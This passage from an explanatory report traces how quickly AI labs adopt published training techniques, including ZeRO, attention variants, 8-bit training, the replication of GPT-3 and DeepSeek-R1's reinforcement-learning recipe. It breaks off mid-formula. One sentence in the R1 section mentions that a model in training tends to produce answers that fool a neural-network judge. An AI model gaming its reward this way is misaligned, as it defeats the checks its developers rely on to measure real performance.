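Other exact speed-ups are easy to check only for organisations that have many chips. ZeRO, which Microsoft researchers published in October 2019, reduces the memory each chip needs for training. When several chips train copies of one model on different examples, each normally stores all the weights, gradients and Adam's running averages. With the usual number formats, this takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 120 gigabytes for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. ZeRO can divide all of this among the chips, which send one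 another the parts they need. With 64 chips, each stores less than 2 gigabytes. The weight updates are the same, apart from rounding.

Barnett's catalogue lists negligible total compute for ZeRO but hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second, about 20 times the figure for FlashAttention. A test needs only a few training steps, but it has to run on hundreds of chips because communication delays and errors may not appear on eight. The integration work also depends on the speed of the links between chips.

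Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter language model trained with ZeRO, in February 2020, four months after the ZeRO paper appeared. Outside Microsoft, DeepMind used ZeRO's method of dividing the optimizer's data to train Gopher. The Gopher paper appeared 26 months after ZeRO's, but DeepMind had trained the model in late 2020, so it adopted the technique within about 14 months.

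## Attention variants: adopted, withdrawn and adopted again

FlashAttention makes attention faster but still compares every token with all earlier ones. Developers who want models to handle very long texts have therefore changed what attention stores or computes. Several of these changes reached other companies' large models within about a year of publication. The Chinese company MiniMax adopted a kind of attention that needs less computation in January 2025, dropped it in October and adopted a different kind in June 2026.

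### Why long texts are expensive

An attention head compares about 500,000 pairs of tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 500 billion in a text of a million. Memory use grows only in proportion to length, but memory is often the tighter limit when a model generates text, because the model rereads the KV cache, the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, for every new token.

MiniMax's M2 model, which uses grouped-query attention, shows the amounts involved. It has 62 layers with eight sets of keys and values each, and every key or value has 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up:

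2 × 8 × 128 × 62 × 2 bytes = 253,952 bytes = 248 kilobytes

The first 2 is for the key and the value, and a kilobyte here is 1,024 bytes. At its release, M2 accepted texts of up to 196,608 tokens. One user's text of that length needs 46.5 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip.

### Three ways to cut the cost

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the cache. DeepSeek introduced it with its DeepSeek-V2 model in May 2024, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) credits it with better performance than grouped-query attention from a much smaller cache. For each token, a layer stores one short list c and computes the keys and values of all heads from it:

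c = W₁h

k = W₂c

v = W₃c

Here h is the layer's input for that token, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are weight matrices. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model also stores a small separate key that carries the token's position. c has 512 numbers and the extra key has 64. Without compression, the model's 128 heads would need 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), from September 2025, lets each token attend to only 2,048 earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra network, the indexer, that scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

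score(t, s) = Σ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over a few small heads, each with its own query qⱼ and weight wⱼ. With two heads, weights of 1 and 0.5, and matches of 3 and −2, the score is 3, because the negative match counts as zero. The layer then runs ordinary attention on only the tokens with the highest scores. At position 131,072, the layer attends to one token in 64. The indexer is trained to reproduce the full attention pattern, which is how it learns which tokens matter.

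Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state. If attention leaves out the softmax, its output for a query q is:

Σ (kₛ · q) vₛ = (Σ vₛkₛᵀ) q

The sum in brackets is a matrix, S, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. For keys and values of 128 numbers it has 16,384 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Versions differ in how they update S. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for Lightning Attention, the version MiniMax used:

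S ← γS + vkᵀ

The constant γ, slightly below 1, makes old information fade. But if the same key appears twice with values 3 and 5, the state returns almost 8, a mixture of the two. Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at NVIDIA and MIT published in December 2024, first checks what the state already returns for the key and writes only the correction:

S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the state now returns 5. The model computes new values of α and β for each token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, gives each dimension of the key its own α, so some information in the state can decay faster than the rest. If all these α values are equal, the rule is the same as Gated DeltaNet's, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out.

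A fixed-size state can't store every detail of a long text, so developers combine linear layers with some layers that can look up individual tokens. Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. The table compares its cache, excluding the fixed states of the KDA layers, with the caches of two other models. The last column is hypothetical for the first two models because they can't accept texts that long.

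| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Numbers per layer and token | Cache per token | Cache for 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 62 | 2,048 | 248 kilobytes | 248 gigabytes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61 | 576 | 68.6 kilobytes | 68.6 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 576 | 27 kilobytes | 27 gigabytes |

DSA reduces computation and memory traffic but doesn't shrink the cache. Any token may become relevant later, so the model has to keep them all, along with an indexer key for each. When Moonshot changed K3's 24 MLA layers to DSA for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the cache grew from 27 to 33 kilobytes per token.

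### How long each technique took

| Technique | Published | First adoption | Outside adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3: 7 months | Kimi K2: 14 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Qwen3.5: 14 months | Qwen3.5: 14 months |
| DSA | September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: 0 months | GLM-5: 5 months |
| KDA | October 2025 | Kimi K3: 9 months | GLM-5.3-Flash: 10 months |

The 2026 dates come from Raschka's gallery. The dates for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 come from *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which lists 59 releases from 14 model families between 2022 and September 2026, and the type of attention each one uses.

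Two of the four techniques appeared in a smaller model first. Alibaba's Qwen team used Gated DeltaNet in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next nine months after publication, and in its flagship series five months later. Moonshot tested KDA in a 48-billion-parameter model. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model beat an otherwise identical one with MLA in every layer on all the paper's tests, while using up to 75 percent less cache. K3 has 58 times as many parameters as that model, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version.

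Moonshot published its KDA code along with the paper, and other companies were ready to use it almost as soon as Moonshot was. The Korean company Upstage released a 250-billion-parameter model with KDA on 22 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, so Upstage must have worked from the 2025 paper and code. Ant Group followed on 4 August with a model from its Ling series, and Z.ai on 26 August with GLM-5.3-Flash.

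DSA reached GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, just under five months after publication. Tencent's Hy4 followed in August (11 months after publication), a trillion-parameter Mistral model in October (13 months) and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November (14 months). DeepSeek had moved its own flagship to newer designs by then. Refinements of DSA spread too. DSA's indexer still scores every earlier token in every layer, and *IndexCache*, published in March 2026, proposed reusing its results across layers. GLM-5.2 used this method in June and Hy4 in August.

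### MiniMax's return to full attention

*MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presented the earliest model with linear attention in Tan's inventory. Seven of every eight layers used Lightning Attention. MiniMax kept this design for its M1 model in June 2025, but M2, released in October, had ordinary attention in all 62 layers.

In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision. The mixed design had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention again. But nobody knew whether those tests would predict performance in a still larger model, or whether the design had other weaknesses that no test covered. Finding out would have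 required far more compute, because harder tasks need more experiments to give a clear signal.

The software wasn't ready either. Linear attention should need less compute than full attention from a few thousand tokens, but memory access limited the speed of many versions, even during training. Serving was harder still. The state was sensitive to rounding, so engineers could not easily store it in fewer bits. They also had to work out how to reuse earlier computation when users continue a conversation, and how to combine linear attention with speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts several tokens for the main model to check. Sun thought all these problems looked solvable.

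MiniMax published no figures for the reasoning weakness. It did publish some for another cheap design it rejected, in which many layers see only a window of nearby tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares the two after pretraining:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding several items in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
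| Finding several items in 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Extracting common words from 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with the help of a long text | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A lab that ran only the first three tests would have found no difference. The comparison may somewhat understate how well sliding windows work, because MiniMax added them to a partly trained model instead of training with them from the start.

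MiniMax (2025) posted its explanation on Hugging Face on 30 October, the same day Zhang and colleagues reported that their mix of KDA and full attention outperformed full attention alone. The two results don't necessarily conflict. KDA has a better update rule than Lightning Attention, Moonshot used one full-attention layer in four where MiniMax had used one in eight, and Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter model may have been too small to show the weakness MiniMax had seen. Moonshot went on to use KDA in K3, which suggests that the weakness wasn't inherent to linear attention, although Moonshot has not published a comparison with full attention at that size.

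MiniMax said that it was still working on efficient attention and expected the benefits to grow as texts became longer. Many people nevertheless concluded that efficient attention was dead, according to *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), a blog post by a developer of models that use it, who disagreed.

In June 2026, MiniMax released M3, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes the method. An indexer scores the earlier tokens, groups them into blocks of 128 and selects 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens. The layer then runs grouped-query attention on those blocks, so the engineers could reuse much of their existing software. MiniMax tested the method on a model with 109 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, and found it on par with full attention. For a text of a million tokens, attention takes 28.4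 times less computation. Reading 2,048 tokens instead of an average of half a million would by itself reduce computation 256-fold, so most of the remaining computation is in the indexer. A successor released in October uses sparse attention in all 60 layers.

Sun co-wrote both the 2025 paper on Lightning Attention and the 2026 paper on sparse attention. The company already knew about efficient attention and believed it could work, but it needed better tests, a method that suited its software, and a product that required it. M3 accepts about five times as much text as M2 did.

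### Why a first-adoption date is not enough

Linear attention dates from June 2020. If MiniMax-01 counts as the first frontier system to use it, the first-adoption lag is 55 months, and the survival curve described earlier would treat the technique as adopted from then on. But MiniMax was still finding out whether it worked after the release, so the 55 months leave out some of the verification time. A useful record would include the dates when each developer started and stopped using a technique.

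A company can adopt a technique after its first large user has dropped it. Ant Group released a trillion-parameter model with Lightning Attention in February 2026, four months after M2 came out without it, and switched to KDA in August. According to jianyuh's *LLM Architecture Evolution*, Mistral replaced sliding windows with ordinary grouped-query attention in Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral later adopted DSA.

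Small dating errors matter more when developers switch techniques. Tan and colleagues list M2 under May 2026, when its full report appeared, and M3 under June. Those dates suggest that MiniMax used full attention for one month, rather than the eight months indicated by the release dates.

Counting how many models use a technique in each period avoids some of these problems. In Tan's inventory, the share of models that mix two or more kinds of attention rose from 0 of 6 in 2022 and 2023 to 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026. Moving M2 to its release year hardly changes these shares. But the counts include models that use sliding-window attention in the mix, so they don't show that most models use linear attention.

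### Are lags getting shorter?

Adoption outside DeepSeek took 14 months for MLA and five for DSA, but the difference is weak evidence that adoption has sped up. Z.ai adopted both techniques at once in GLM-5, 21 months after MLA's publication and five months after DSA's. Those lags differ only because DeepSeek published MLA 16 months before DSA. Z.ai's previous generation, GLM-4.5, still used grouped-query attention, and the savings from DSA may have given Z.ai a reason to adopt MLA as well. For a lab that already used MLA, such as Moonshot, DSA was a fairly small addition.

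It is fairest to compare MLA and DSA at the same age. In Tan's inventory, one outside developer had adopted each technique within twelve months of its publication. MLA was used in MiniCPM3, which has 4 billion parameters, and DSA in GLM-5, which has 744 billion. Raschka's gallery also lists Tencent's Hy4 as using DSA, but it covers more developers than Tan's inventory. This is some evidence that DSA reached large models faster than MLA did, though it rests on very few cases.

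First adoption would also come sooner if there were more developers, even if no single lab became any faster. Suppose each of n labs adopts a technique at a random time within 24 months of its publication. The first adoption then comes after 24/(n + 1) months on average, which is six months for three labs and two months for eleven. Many more companies release large open-weight models now than in 2022, so this effect is probably substantial.

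Quick adoption is also easier to see in models that can be inspected. Anyone could find DSA in GLM-5's published files on the day of its release, whereas early uses in closed models leave no public record. Tan and colleagues could not classify even Moonshot's own Kimi k1.5, from January 2025, because the company had not disclosed the model's attention design. Short lags are not new, though, as Google added residual connections to an image network in 2016 within two months of their publication.

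Open publication probably saves time too. A company that downloads working code for KDA has less to build, and one that can test DeepSeek's finished model has less to verify. Outsiders ran long-text tests on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp soon after its release, and in one it scored four points higher than its full-attention predecessor. Lags for new attention designs have therefore probably shortened somewhat among developers of open-weight models, though by less than the fall from 14 months to five suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the attention designs of their leading models, so these records can't show whether their lags have shortened too.

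## Testing whether a published technique works at full scale

Labs judge new techniques mainly by extrapolating from smaller models. Even careful predictions can be wrong, as MiniMax found with its mix of linear and full attention.

### From a published claim to a full-sized run

The team starts by reproducing the published result, ideally with the inventors' code and settings. If the gain doesn't appear, either the team's code has a bug or the gain depended on something the paper left out. Hugging Face also recommends checking that the evaluation software reproduces the scores others have published for existing models.

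Next, the team tunes its existing design as carefully as the new one, because many published gains, including those of several optimizers, came from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. Then it runs ablations, changing one thing at a time. Some changes also alter the number of parameters. Grouped-query attention, for example, removes some, so the team has to enlarge another part of the network to keep the comparison fair.

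Developers can reduce the compute an ablation needs by training on fewer tokens or using a smaller model. Hugging Face tested changes to SmolLM3 at its full size of 3 billion parameters, but trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. Moonshot used smaller models for some of its Kimi K2 tests. One had 3 billion parameters, with half a billion active, while K2 has a trillion, with 32 billion active.

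If the technique still helps, the team repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, plots loss against compute for both designs, and extends the two curves to the size of the planned run. It then decides whether the predicted gain justifies the engineering work and the risk. Techniques that speed up a computation without changing its result can skip most of these steps.

### Telling a small gain from noise

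Two runs with identical settings end with slightly different losses, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Narang and colleagues trained their baseline transformer five times for 65,536 steps and got an average loss of 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If σ is this standard deviation and δ is the true difference between two designs, the number of runs needed for each design is roughly:

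n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The table applies the formula to three differences that Narang and colleagues measured, using σ = 0.005 throughout.

| Change to the baseline | Difference in loss | Runs of each design |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 0.055 | 1 |
| RMSNorm | 0.015 | 2 |
| GELU, a smoother activation function | 0.003 | 45 |

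A standard Hugging Face ablation trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on eight chips, or 288 chip-hours. If its noise were the same, confirming a difference of 0.003 would take 90 runs, or almost 26,000 chip-hours.

Such a small gain can still be worth having. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted a curve to the losses of small transformers:

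L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. At a loss of 2.9 on this curve, lowering the loss by 0.003 takes about 3 percent more compute, and lowering it by 0.01 takes 11 percent more. Three percent of the compute for the largest Llama 3.1 model is more than Meta used to train the largest Llama 2.

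Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that one will seem to help by chance. Zhao and colleagues compared 19 modifications with a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline. If each comparison has a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 percent. Three baseline runs scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent on a set of twelve tests, so the team treated gains below about half a point as noise. Six modifications seemed to help, but only two passed a stricter threshold that allowed for the number of comparisons. One of them was the mix of pre-norm and post-norm that broke down at 3 billion parameters.

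### Few published modifications helped elsewhere

Narang and colleagues wanted to know why most proposed changes to the transformer had never been widely adopted. They rebuilt many of them in Google's T5 software and trained each on about 34 billion tokens with nearly the same settings. They also tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. Of the 51 variants in their main comparison, 15 ended pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838.

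| Change | Variants that helped | Final loss | Drawback or connection to T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated feed-forward layers, such as SwiGLU | 5 | 1.789–1.814 | First tested on T5 |
| RMSNorm | 1 | 1.821 | None |
| More layers, or different sharing of the word tables | 3 | 1.827–1.834 | Slightly slower or more parameters |
| Mixture of softmaxes in the output layer | 1 | 1.821 | 36 percent slower |
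| Synthesizer, a change to attention | 2 | 1.828 | Developed in the same software |
| Mixture-of-experts and Switch Transformer | 2 | 1.758–1.785 | Same software, 3 to 5 times as many parameters |
| Product key memory | 1 | 1.798 | 14 times slower in this software |

RMSNorm was therefore the only change that came from outside Google's software and helped without requiring extra computing resources. Bugs probably don't explain the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

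Using the same settings for every variant favours the baseline, because its settings were already known to work. Narang and colleagues tried to improve one failed design, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 other configurations. Only two lowered its initial loss of 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. They argued that a useful change shouldn't depend on finding special settings.

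SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts were among the changes that improved a 223-million-parameter model in tests in February 2021. All three later became standard, but SwiGLU and RMSNorm took another two years to reach majority adoption, and mixture-of-experts took longer. A lack of evidence from small models can't have been the main cause of that delay.

### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halves every eight months, which implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain this gain by removing or replacing well-known components in small transformers and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying all the gains together, including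 the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, gave a predicted improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement was only 7.9 times, probably because some of the techniques fix the same problem.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, however, from 7.9 times at a fairly high loss to 29 times at a lower one. The fitted curves explain why. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain:

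gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives an advantage of about 77 times. By contrast, as compute grew, modern and 2017-style transformers improved at almost the same rate.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a technique with a constant gain needs testing at only one size, while one whose gain changes with compute needs testing at many. A lab doesn't know in advance which kind it has. Suppose a new design's gain is 0.9 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, meaning it wastes a tenth of the compute, and grows with compute C as C^0.05. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the gain is 1.01, which looks like no effect. At 10²⁴ FLOP it is 1.8. A lab that tested only at the two smaller sizes would probably drop the design, even though it would nearly halve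 the compute needed for a large run.

A lab that tests a technique at small sizes has to assume that the trend continues at full scale, so more small tests would not settle whether the technique works there. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas for dividing compute between model size and data. Under those formulas, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP should use about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule from 2022, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives roughly 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The two recommendations had performed similarly at small sizes, but the gap between them widened as training runs grew. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 formulas partly to the small models used in the original experiments.

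Gundlach's extrapolation has the same weakness. The team's models had at most 29 million parameters, and the team extended the curves to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP, where it estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves that estimate to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho, who led the earlier estimate, found the argument for scale-dependence fairly convincing but called this kind of extrapolation "heroic" in spirit because it covers about five orders of magnitude.

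### How much have core techniques gained since 2018?

Byrnes (2026) used these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that improvements to the core of training have been modest. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes estimates that changes to network design, optimizers and the like have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This estimate allows a factor of two or three for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five other changes Gundlach's team examined, and two for everything the team left out. Byrnes counts better data, longer texts, faster code and reinforcement learning separately, and doesn't dispute their importance.

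In the comments on the post, one reader objected that Gundlach's team had tested six of more than forty innovations, and that Muon alone gave a twofold gain. A coauthor of the study replied that it covered only techniques up to 2023. The best-tuned comparisons of optimizers also put Muon's gain well below twofold. The commenter also cited DeepMind's Gopher, which matched two later families of models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data, which included about 20 times as much text from books, could explain this. The criticism did lead Byrnes to revise his original estimate of a three- to fivefold gain.

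Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a much higher figure of about fourfold a year. He describes frequent gains of about 1.2 times, occasional gains of 2 times and rare gains of 10 times. Byrnes suspects that his figure counts some improvements twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency that a larger cluster had lost. Outsiders can't check, because the labs don't publish lists of their improvements.

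The size of a typical gain affects the adoption lag because smaller gains take more testing to confirm. If twenty changes together produced a tenfold gain, the average gain from each would be about 12 percent. By Gundlach's curve, a gain of that size lowers the loss by about 0.01 at a loss of 2.9, which takes four runs of each design to confirm. A twofold gain would be clear from one run of each.

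### Staged tests of 8-bit training

Training with 8-bit numbers shows how a lab can move through these stages. Most models use 16-bit numbers for the large matrix multiplications. Recent NVIDIA chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, but the rounding is much coarser. In September 2022, engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed two 8-bit formats. One has a maximum of 448 and represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 0.125. The other covers a wider range, but its steps are twice as large.

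"FP8 Formats for Deep Learning" reported training models with up to 175 billion parameters in 8-bit formats and matching 16-bit results. However, the training simulated these formats by rounding numbers before ordinary multiplication. DeepSeek found a problem that this simulation could not reveal. Its chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long lists of products of 8-bit numbers, and the error could reach almost 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

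DeepSeek also had to deal with outliers. A program scales a list of numbers to fit the format's range, so one very large number can push small ones down to zero. If the largest is 1,000, scaling it down to 448 turns 0.001 into 0.00045, which rounds to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group.

According to its technical report, DeepSeek then compared 8-bit and 16-bit training at two sizes. The smaller model had 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger had about 230 billion and trained on 0.9 trillion. The losses differed by less than 0.25 percent, or 0.005 at a loss of 2, which is about the same as the noise Narang's team measured. The engineers also found a bad variant using the smaller model, whose training diverged when they used coarser groups for some of the gradients. DeepSeek-V3 followed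 in December 2024, 27 months after the formats were published.

Each version in the larger test used about a thirtieth of DeepSeek-V3's compute. Meta's tests of grouped-query attention and Moonshot's first large test of Muon used a similar share of the compute for their final training runs. These three cases suggest how close to full scale a lab wants to test a technique before committing to it, but they are too few to establish a rule.

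Before DeepSeek, the startup Inflection had reported using 8-bit training for a large model, Inflection-2, in November 2023. This was 14 months after the technique was published, but Inflection gave few details that others could use. DeepSeek's success did not convince every developer to use 8-bit training. Hugging Face lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 as a 16-bit model, although its design is based on DeepSeek-V3 and it was released seven months later.

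### What testing costs in chips and days

Hugging Face published a full account of the compute it used to pretrain SmolLM3, including more than a hundred ablations.

| Work | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for the later stage of pretraining | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 192–384 | 7 | 46,080 |

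Hugging Face's ablations and debugging used 58 percent as much compute as its main training run. The ablations took 25 days of a project that lasted about three months, even though the team started from a proven design. A lab testing a new kind of attention would probably need more testing.

A team with 192 chips can run 24 of the standard 1-billion-parameter ablations at the same time, either to test different techniques or to repeat the same test and measure the noise. It can also train models of several sizes at once. But each ablation still takes a day and a half, and if a fault appears only in larger models, as with Hyper-Connections and Muon, the team has to train a larger model to find it before testing a fix.

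Labs also choose to run some tests one after another to save compute. Suppose a lab has 20 candidates and three test sizes, which use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute per candidate and take 2, 7 and 21 days. If five candidates pass the first test and two pass the second, testing in stages uses 270 units and takes 30 days. Running every test at once would take nine fewer days but use 2,220 units, about eight times as much, mostly on techniques that the small test would have eliminated.

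### False gains and missed gains

A lab's tests can lead it to adopt a technique that doesn't help or reject one that does. Suppose 10 of 100 published techniques help, and the lab's test detects 80 percent of real gains with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. On average, the lab will accept 8 good techniques and 4.5 useless ones. Stricter testing keeps more useless techniques out of the full-scale training run but misses more gains. Repeating the test on the techniques that passed cuts the useless ones to about 0.2, but leaves only 6.4 of the 10 good ones.

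Loss alone can also fail to show how much a change hurts performance. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a simpler function, the loss rose by only 2.4 percent, but the average test score fell by 16 percentage points. Small tests are better at showing whether a technique helps than at ranking techniques. All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the baseline, but the one that had ranked first at the smaller size came sixth, and the one that had ranked seventh came first. These are single runs, so some of the change in ranking is probably noise.

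In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be safely ruled out for a large one. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that a technique could reduce performance at small sizes and improve it at large ones. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be an example. Ho thinks it would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

In Zhao's tests, Hyper-Connections lowered the average score by 2 points and attention residuals lowered it by 6. DeepSeek V4 nevertheless uses a version of Hyper-Connections, and Kimi K3 uses attention residuals. The tests were not quite fair to either technique, because Zhao's team did not tune the settings for each one and left out part of the original Hyper-Connections design. But a busy lab might well run the same quick test and drop a technique based on the result.

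Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped models trained with little compute but hurt those trained with a lot. An engineer who adopts a technique that helps only small models may eventually notice that the large model falls short of its predicted loss. It is harder to discover that a rejected technique would have helped the large model, because nothing goes wrong, and the lab may not reconsider it until a rival releases a model that uses it.

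## How fast rival labs reproduce a whole training recipe

When small tests leave a lab in doubt, a rival's model can show that an approach works at full scale. How long the lab then needs to catch up depends on what counts as catching up. It can match the rival's scores by any means, including a different method or more compute, try to rebuild the rival's method from hints in an announcement, or follow a published recipe that covers the data, the algorithm and the settings. Only following a recipe has an adoption lag in the strict sense, because only a recipe has a publication date. A lab that was already working on something similar can match a score in almost no time.

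### GPT-3 and the 23 months to OPT-175B

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The paper gave the model's design and settings, but OpenAI released neither the weights nor the training code. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traces how other organisations obtained comparable models. Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense, predicts text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

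DeepMind was the first rival lab to reproduce the GPT-3 recipe, finishing Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It kept Gopher private for another year, so the gap between the publication dates is 19 months.

By Cottier's definitions, Gopher was incremental research rather than a replication of GPT-3. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if its developers trained the same architecture from scratch and came within 2 percent of the original's benchmark scores. Incremental research makes a fairly small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better. Gopher fits that description because it was larger than GPT-3 and used RMSNorm. Cottier found nine such models before anyone replicated GPT-3, most of them from May 2021 onwards.

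Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was the first successful replication of GPT-3. Meta largely copied GPT-3's settings (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). OPT's accuracy was about 2 percent lower than GPT-3's on average over 14 tests, so it only just met Cottier's definition of a successful replication. GPT-3's published settings did little to help Meta keep the training run going on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and when the loss diverged, the engineers had to lower the learning rate and resume from an earlier saved copy of the model.

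Even so, the work took only a small part of the 23 months. Cottier estimates that Meta had a trained model 78 days after starting the project and published about four months later. Meta therefore began about 16 months after the GPT-3 paper.

Cottier thinks the cost of compute was the main obstacle for most organisations trying to replicate GPT-3, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained large models. He puts GPT-3's final training run at $12 million and the whole project's compute, including experiments, at $49 million. For OPT, a later replication, the figures are $1.7 million and $6 million, partly because of newer chips and better public software. He estimates that an organisation with a compute budget of about $10 million needed about four people with two years of relevant experience between them, and that one with $2 million could make so few mistakes that only the top three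 to seven labs had the necessary skills and hardware.

Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and engineers, but according to Rethink Priorities, they weren't convinced that larger language models would be so useful or that the benefits of scale were so predictable. But Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that the company had begun scaling up language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both labs by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He estimates that the missing training code delayed Meta, a large lab, by two weeks, and EleutherAI's smaller project by two months.

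### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long series of intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, o1 solved 74.4 percent of the problems with one attempt per problem, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o.

OpenAI disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It did not disclose the algorithm, data or settings, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive advantage. Rivals therefore had proof that the approach worked, but only a few hints about how to reproduce it.

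DeepSeek released R1 and a detailed recipe on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which started from the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained it on questions whose answers a program can check. The program compared answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran code on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge on these tasks because a model in training tends to find answers that fool it. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

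The algorithm that turns these rewards into weight updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's runs. The program then calculates an advantage A for each answer from its reward r:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, they earn the same score and the model learns nothing from the question.

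More precisely, training maximises the group's average of:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ

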